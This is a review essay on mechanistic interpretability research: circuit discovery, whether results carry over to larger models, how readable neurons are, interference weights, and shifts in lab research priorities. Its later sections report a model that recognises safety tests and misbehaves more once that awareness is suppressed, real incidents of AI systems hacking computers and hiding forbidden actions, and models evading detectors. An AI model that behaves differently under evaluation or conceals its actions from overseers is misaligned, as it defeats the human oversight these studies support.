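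The traced circuits are approximate, since they retained much of the models' performance on their own only after small changes. But the difference between memorising and looking up is real, because only looking up gives good predictions on chains that weren't in the training data. The circuits differ between trained models, or between stages of training, rather than being alternative subsets of one finished model.

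### Edges or a coarser description

Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a discovered circuit as one of many valid realisations of a task. That conclusion would undermine benchmarks that reward a method for recovering one reference circuit or for finding the smallest. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This standard is reasonable for prediction or control, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

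The other response is that edges are too fine a level of description. If many sets of edges implement the same copying procedure, the explanation should be the procedure, and a list of edges is only one way to locate it. The Pythia results support this view for copying. Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* similarly finds a circuit for each prompt and keeps the components that appear in a chosen share of those circuits.

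A coarser description still needs a strict test. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from each component where a shared edge began, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the shared edges, so much of the apparent success came from connections the search had discarded. They also cite evidence that the same head can carry different signals for different sentence templates, so two circuits with the same heads may not perform the same computation.

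For the Mary-and-John task, nobody has shown either that Chen and colleagues' circuits implement a common procedure or that the model contains several independent ones. Makou and colleagues suggest ablating several circuits together to find out whether a model has independent routes to the same answer, but they did not run this experiment.

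## What circuits in small models show about larger ones

Most known circuits come from models with fewer than two billion parameters, while the largest models of 2026 have trillions. Work on small models could still help with large ones if the same methods work, the same mechanisms appear, or circuits stay sparse as models grow. The evidence for these three possibilities differs, and one can be true without the others. For example, a method that works well on a large model may find a mechanism that no small model has.

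### Running the methods on larger models

The search methods have also worked well on larger models. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used direct attribution and activation patching to study how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They found a small set of heads that attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Researchers later used Edge Pruning to find a working circuit in a model with 13 billion parameters.

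Explaining those heads was harder. They seemed to identify an answer partly by its place in the list, but this did not fully explain their behavior when the researchers replaced the letters A to D with random labels. Bhaskar and colleagues had the same difficulty and could not interpret most of their 13-billion-parameter circuit.

Attribution also takes less compute than it used to. EAP-IG needs several backward passes because it averages gradients between two prompts. RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used, needs only one. It treats the model as linear around the current prompt by freezing the divisors in the normalisation layers, the multipliers in the neurons' activation function, and the attention weights. As in EAP, a neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the two prompts times a gradient, but RelP takes the gradient from the linearised model. Where the model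 multiplies two computed quantities a and b, RelP halves the gradient. Otherwise it would attribute the whole product ab to a and again to b, and the scores would add up to twice the real contribution.

In Llama 3.1 8B, RelP gave better circuits in almost every setting than integrated gradients did with ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model, so RelP's linearisation affects only the ranking of neurons.

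They also tried the method without paired prompts, which ordinary text doesn't have, by using zero in place of the partner prompt's activation. They report that their main findings still held. But someone still had to choose the two verb forms to compare, so the method doesn't yet apply to a behaviour that nobody has reduced to a score.

### Mechanisms that recur

Induction heads are the oldest example of a mechanism that carried over from small models to larger ones. Researchers first described them in two-layer models without MLP blocks, and in 2022 found heads with the same behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. There was causal evidence in the small models that these heads are responsible for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, but the evidence in the large models was mostly correlational.

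In 2024, researchers followed the circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same types of components appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual attention heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over, but the algorithm the circuit carried out stayed the same.

The most detailed recent case is in-context learning itself. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, learns invented labels. Each line of the prompt has a sentence, an arrow and a label. For instance, "bar" might follow every complaint and "foo" every compliment. The last line ends at the arrow, and the model has to supply the label. It can't have memorised the answer in training, because the labels have no fixed meaning.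 Their account of the circuit has four parts:

1. **Storing.** About 20 heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to its sentence, and add the sentence's class to the residual stream at the label.
2. **Matching.** At the last arrow, about 90 heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes. They copy the labels that match.
3. **Gating.** Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the matching heads attend to the start of the prompt and favour no label.
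4. **Suppressing.** About two dozen heads lower the score of the most recent label. Without them, the model's preference for the right label nearly triples, but the model becomes biased towards whichever label came last.

In the third part, the start of the prompt serves as an attention sink, much like the learned constant in the bracket-counting circuit.

Two experiments show that the heads find a label by its class, using the attention keys at its position, and then copy its identity from the values there. The score is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (natural-log units). Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt lowered the score by 7.18 nats, and patching only the attention values at the labels in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of this drop. In the other experiment, Gao and Gao kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence of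 the other class. This lowered the score by 2.87 nats, and patching only the attention keys at the labels in the same layers reproduced 2.35 nats of the drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the score by only 0.08 nats, so little else about the sentence seems to matter.

Several of these parts have counterparts in the Mary-and-John circuit of GPT-2 Small. The gate starts from duplicate token heads, the matching heads are induction heads that match a class instead of a repeated word, and the suppressing heads are a kind of negative head. This is good evidence that the same types of component also appear in a model about 30 times larger, despite the different task.

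Gao and Gao found the same types of component in SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, and a family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but the specific heads differed between models. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because changing the class of one sentence moved Llama's score by only 0.23 nats.

Gao and Gao also trained a small transformer on the task from scratch. It developed the same parts, but the gate appeared only when training penalised retrieval. A toy model can therefore reproduce a larger model's mechanism if its training creates the same pressures. But a researcher who studied only the version trained without the penalty would not have known to look for a gate in Qwen.

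### Mechanisms that differ

The Mary-and-John task shows how much a toy model can differ from a general one. Researchers trained transformers without MLP blocks or normalisation on a symbolic version of the task, and a one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly. One head's contribution is additive and the other's is contrastive, and together they pick out the right name. A two-layer model with one head per layer did about as well by passing information from the first layer to the second.

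Neither solution resembles the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small, probably because the toy models had only one thing to learn, while GPT-2 Small learned to predict web pages and uses its heads for many purposes. A minimal circuit shows what a task requires, but it's a poor predictor of what a general language model does.

Results can fail to carry over even between neighbouring model sizes. Circuit probing found a circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small but not in GPT-2 Medium, although the larger model also makes verbs agree.

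Some mechanisms may be absent or too weak to notice in small models. For example, to write "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" over "a" before it writes the noun. Researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at representing the coming word in advance and using it to make such choices. Someone who studied only the smallest models would probably have concluded that language models don't plan ahead.

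Scale can also change the effect of a component that small models already have. Suppose the examples in a prompt label pleasant sentences "negative" and unpleasant ones "positive". Earlier research found that only large models follow such flipped labels against the ordinary meaning of the words. Among the models Gao and Gao compared, those that followed flipped labels better had suppressing heads that counteracted word meaning more strongly. This is a correlation across a few sizes of one model family, but it suggests how a new behaviour can appear without a new type of component.

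### Sparsity in larger models

The 2024 study of Pythia found that larger models tend to have larger circuits. The question is how quickly circuits grow relative to model size.

Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons. Ablating these neurons removed nearly all of the logit difference, so they are almost fully necessary. Results for two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. The circuits were about as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features, so for this task researchers gain little by training an autoencoder.

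Still, the 200 neurons are not a complete circuit, because the count covers only MLP neurons and the attention heads keep working normally. The sentences also came from four simple templates.

Arora and colleagues also studied a harder task, in which the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. The model therefore seems to do some two-step reasoning that researchers can find and edit in its neurons.

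In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the much broader claim that most neurons in modern language models are understandable on their own, including in models with trillions of parameters. Neurons in one such model, Qwen3-32B, can take positive or negative values, and a "neuron pole" is apparently one of these two directions. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

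By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their earlier one-layer model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and better models, and thinks that researchers misread much of the evidence for superposition. On this account, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually started by responding to one of them and gradually extended to the others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had combined two unrelated features at random.

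Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an old image classifier, with newer architectural features and at sizes spanning a factor of 300. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If this pattern is general, neurons should become more specific as models grow, rather than harder to interpret. But this evidence comes from image models, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages for language models depend on what counts as one job.

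Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these blocks raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

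- A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
- It was possible to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

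The simulation and the new text are more convincing tests than the comparison with random text. A random passage will rarely mention Colorado, for example, so even a rough description of a Colorado neuron would do well in that comparison. The simulation works best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

In the ablation result, the strongest 7.8% of activations are a different set for each token, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons. A model can also have sparse, readable neurons and still need thousands of them for one answer, so the result doesn't give the size of the circuit for any particular task.

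A second group, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reached similar but more modest conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose neurons in openly available models by what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added.

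The claims remain contested, and they matter commercially. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

### The texts that researchers choose

The best objection to the Goodfire results concerns the data. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous forum post, asks which prompts and documents the measurements came from. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, and neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may not be easy to describe elsewhere. The post proposes harder tests:

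- patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- strings of random words
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise in training
- prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

The post contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that the results fail on such texts. It also proposes that an explanation should let someone predict more about the model's behaviour than they could by reading the prompt. Few published circuits come with a test of this.

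The circuit that Gao and Gao traced belongs to the first category of harder tests, and it is not sparse in the sense of needing only a few heads. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so an answer that needs 1.3 nats takes at least seven heads. Ablating six of the heads that store classes did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers. Gao and Gao also cut the connections into the matching heads and found that about 60% of the effect of changing a class passes through them. Amplifying a few of the matching heads could not make up for the others.

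The heads are fairly easy to understand individually. A single matching head attends to different positions for the two classes, but its output is too weak to decide the answer. A model can therefore have readable components without having a small circuit, and the Goodfire results are mainly evidence of readable components.

A circuit can have more heads in a larger model and still take up a smaller share of it. In Qwen3-4B, about 130 heads store, match or suppress, assuming none has two roles. That is five times as many as in the Mary-and-John circuit, but only about 12% of the model's 1,152 heads, while the Mary-and-John circuit uses 18% of the heads in GPT-2 Small. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the criteria for including a head were different, and the count of 130 leaves out the additional heads that the gate needs.

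### Interference weights

Tracing circuits one task at a time will never describe a model completely. A more ambitious approach is to read the weights directly, as a programmer reads source code, which would explain the model's behaviour on every input. An earlier article in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggested that this may depend on whether researchers can ignore interference weights, which connect features in ways that are useless or harmful to the model.

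*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, tests the idea in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Researchers at Anthropic first rewrote the model in terms of virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another. The units were tokens, positions, output logits, and 4,096 features that a second model had learned from the MLP block.

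Interference arises because the units outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. This model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so the direct path from input token to output logit involves about 16.8 million virtual weights. These all come from two matrices that together have about 2.1 million parameters and are connected through a stream of 256 dimensions. The model can't set each virtual weight separately, so giving one a useful value also changes others.

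One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model has to predict "E". On the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Someone who interpreted the model by its largest weights would see a connection that serves no purpose.

The researchers therefore measured two other properties of each weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output, for better or worse:

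effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)],

where a is the list of amounts the weight adds to the logits, p is the model's output distribution, and E is the average over the training text. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a single token. If that token has a probability of 50%, the effectiveness in that context is ½ · 4 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.5. If the probability is 0.01%, it is only about 0.0002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it always points to tokens that the rest of the model has ruled out.

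The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07 nats.

Rewriting the one-layer model's 2.9 million parameters as virtual weights gives about 331 million of them. When the researchers kept only 1% of these weights, roughly the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights had positive average helpfulness. That figure alone is weak evidence, since about half of useless weights would also appear helpful by chance, but tens of percent were still helpful after the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty. This implies that the model has tens of millions of helpful weights.

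A less strict standard, keeping 90% of the total helpfulness, would require an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million. This is still nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, though the virtual weights might be easier to understand.

The problem gets worse with scale because the number of possible connections between two layers is the product of their feature counts. Two layers with a million features each have a trillion possible connections. Measuring helpfulness already takes a lot of compute in the one-layer model, where the researchers used a billion tokens to estimate it for samples of weights. They say neither measure scales well to the largest models.

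A better set of units might change the result. The researchers suggest that the model could be dense when described by single tokens but sparse when described by languages or parts of speech. Some of the 4,096 features also respond to several unrelated things, and the model's loss was still falling when training ended. The experiment therefore shows that removing interference isn't enough with these units, but it doesn't rule out a readable description.

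This is also consistent with the small circuits in Llama. Subject–verb agreement may need only 200 neurons, but a language model does a great many other things, and a list of all the weights has to account for those too.

### Why two research teams changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, say they were disappointed by the progress that they and others had made towards it. They name several obstacles:

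- Superposition makes features hard to isolate, especially when a feature is spread across layers.
- Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations only approximately, and the error shows no sign of disappearing.
- Models repair themselves after an ablation, so the results of causal experiments are hard to read.
- Important behaviours now involve long chains of reasoning, tool use and many turns of conversation, while most methods explain a single prediction.
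- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the best ordinary ones.

Their main positive example comes from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted it from the activations during the safety tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda says that pursuing near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result.

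The example shows that a simple method can solve an important problem without finding a circuit. The method worked because the researchers already knew which concept to look for and could write two prompts that differed in it. Nanda and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. They also warn that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention removes a model's awareness of being tested or has some other effect.

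The team now prefers projects with a concrete test of success, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Nanda and colleagues describe reverse engineering as one of several approaches worth pursuing, but argue that an additional researcher would usually achieve more on other work.

Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) says that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, built from interpretable components. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

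Lindsey emphasises urgency. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including AI systems attacking other people's computers and trying to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model represented internally when it acted. A partial answer now may be more useful than a complete one in ten years.

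### The case for continuing

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing. It compares current methods to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. A full mechanistic account might do the same when two explanations of a model's behaviour, such as honest cooperation and deliberate deception, predict the same outputs.

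The other main argument is that future models may work very differently from current ones, and if researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

The post also argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can measure whether a description of a feature predicts its activations, and whether a circuit passes causal scrubbing or a similar test. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. As evidence of progress, the post compares the Mary-and-John circuit, which has 26 heads with 64 channels each, with circuits in weight-sparse models that explain behaviour of similar complexity using about six channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, because those models were built to have small circuits, and the post acknowledges that it isn't a direct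 one.

Scale matters less on this view, because a method that never works on the largest models could still help researchers learn to interpret them. An interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, might reveal recurring patterns that make the next model easier to interpret. Duplicate token, induction and negative heads recur in Qwen, which supports this hope. But the patterns would have to include those that appear only under particular training conditions, such as the gate, or only in larger models.

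One commenter on the post questions whether the goal is coherent, because a large model contains far more detail than a person could hold in mind. Even answering one narrow question requires some assurance that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, and self-repair and negative heads make that assurance hard to get. Another commenter suggests that a deeper understanding might be harder for a model to evade than simpler methods. If developers train a model to avoid whatever a detector flags, the model may learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour.

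The DeepMind team's emphasis on foreseeable benefits also drew criticism. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and that demanding results within ten years steers people away from basic science. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

A mathematician who commented on the ambitious proposal suggested that there might be a valid mechanistic explanation for each region of the data but none that covers all of it. This would partly satisfy both sides, because researchers could explain any behaviour they chose to study but could still be surprised by a prompt outside the regions they had covered.
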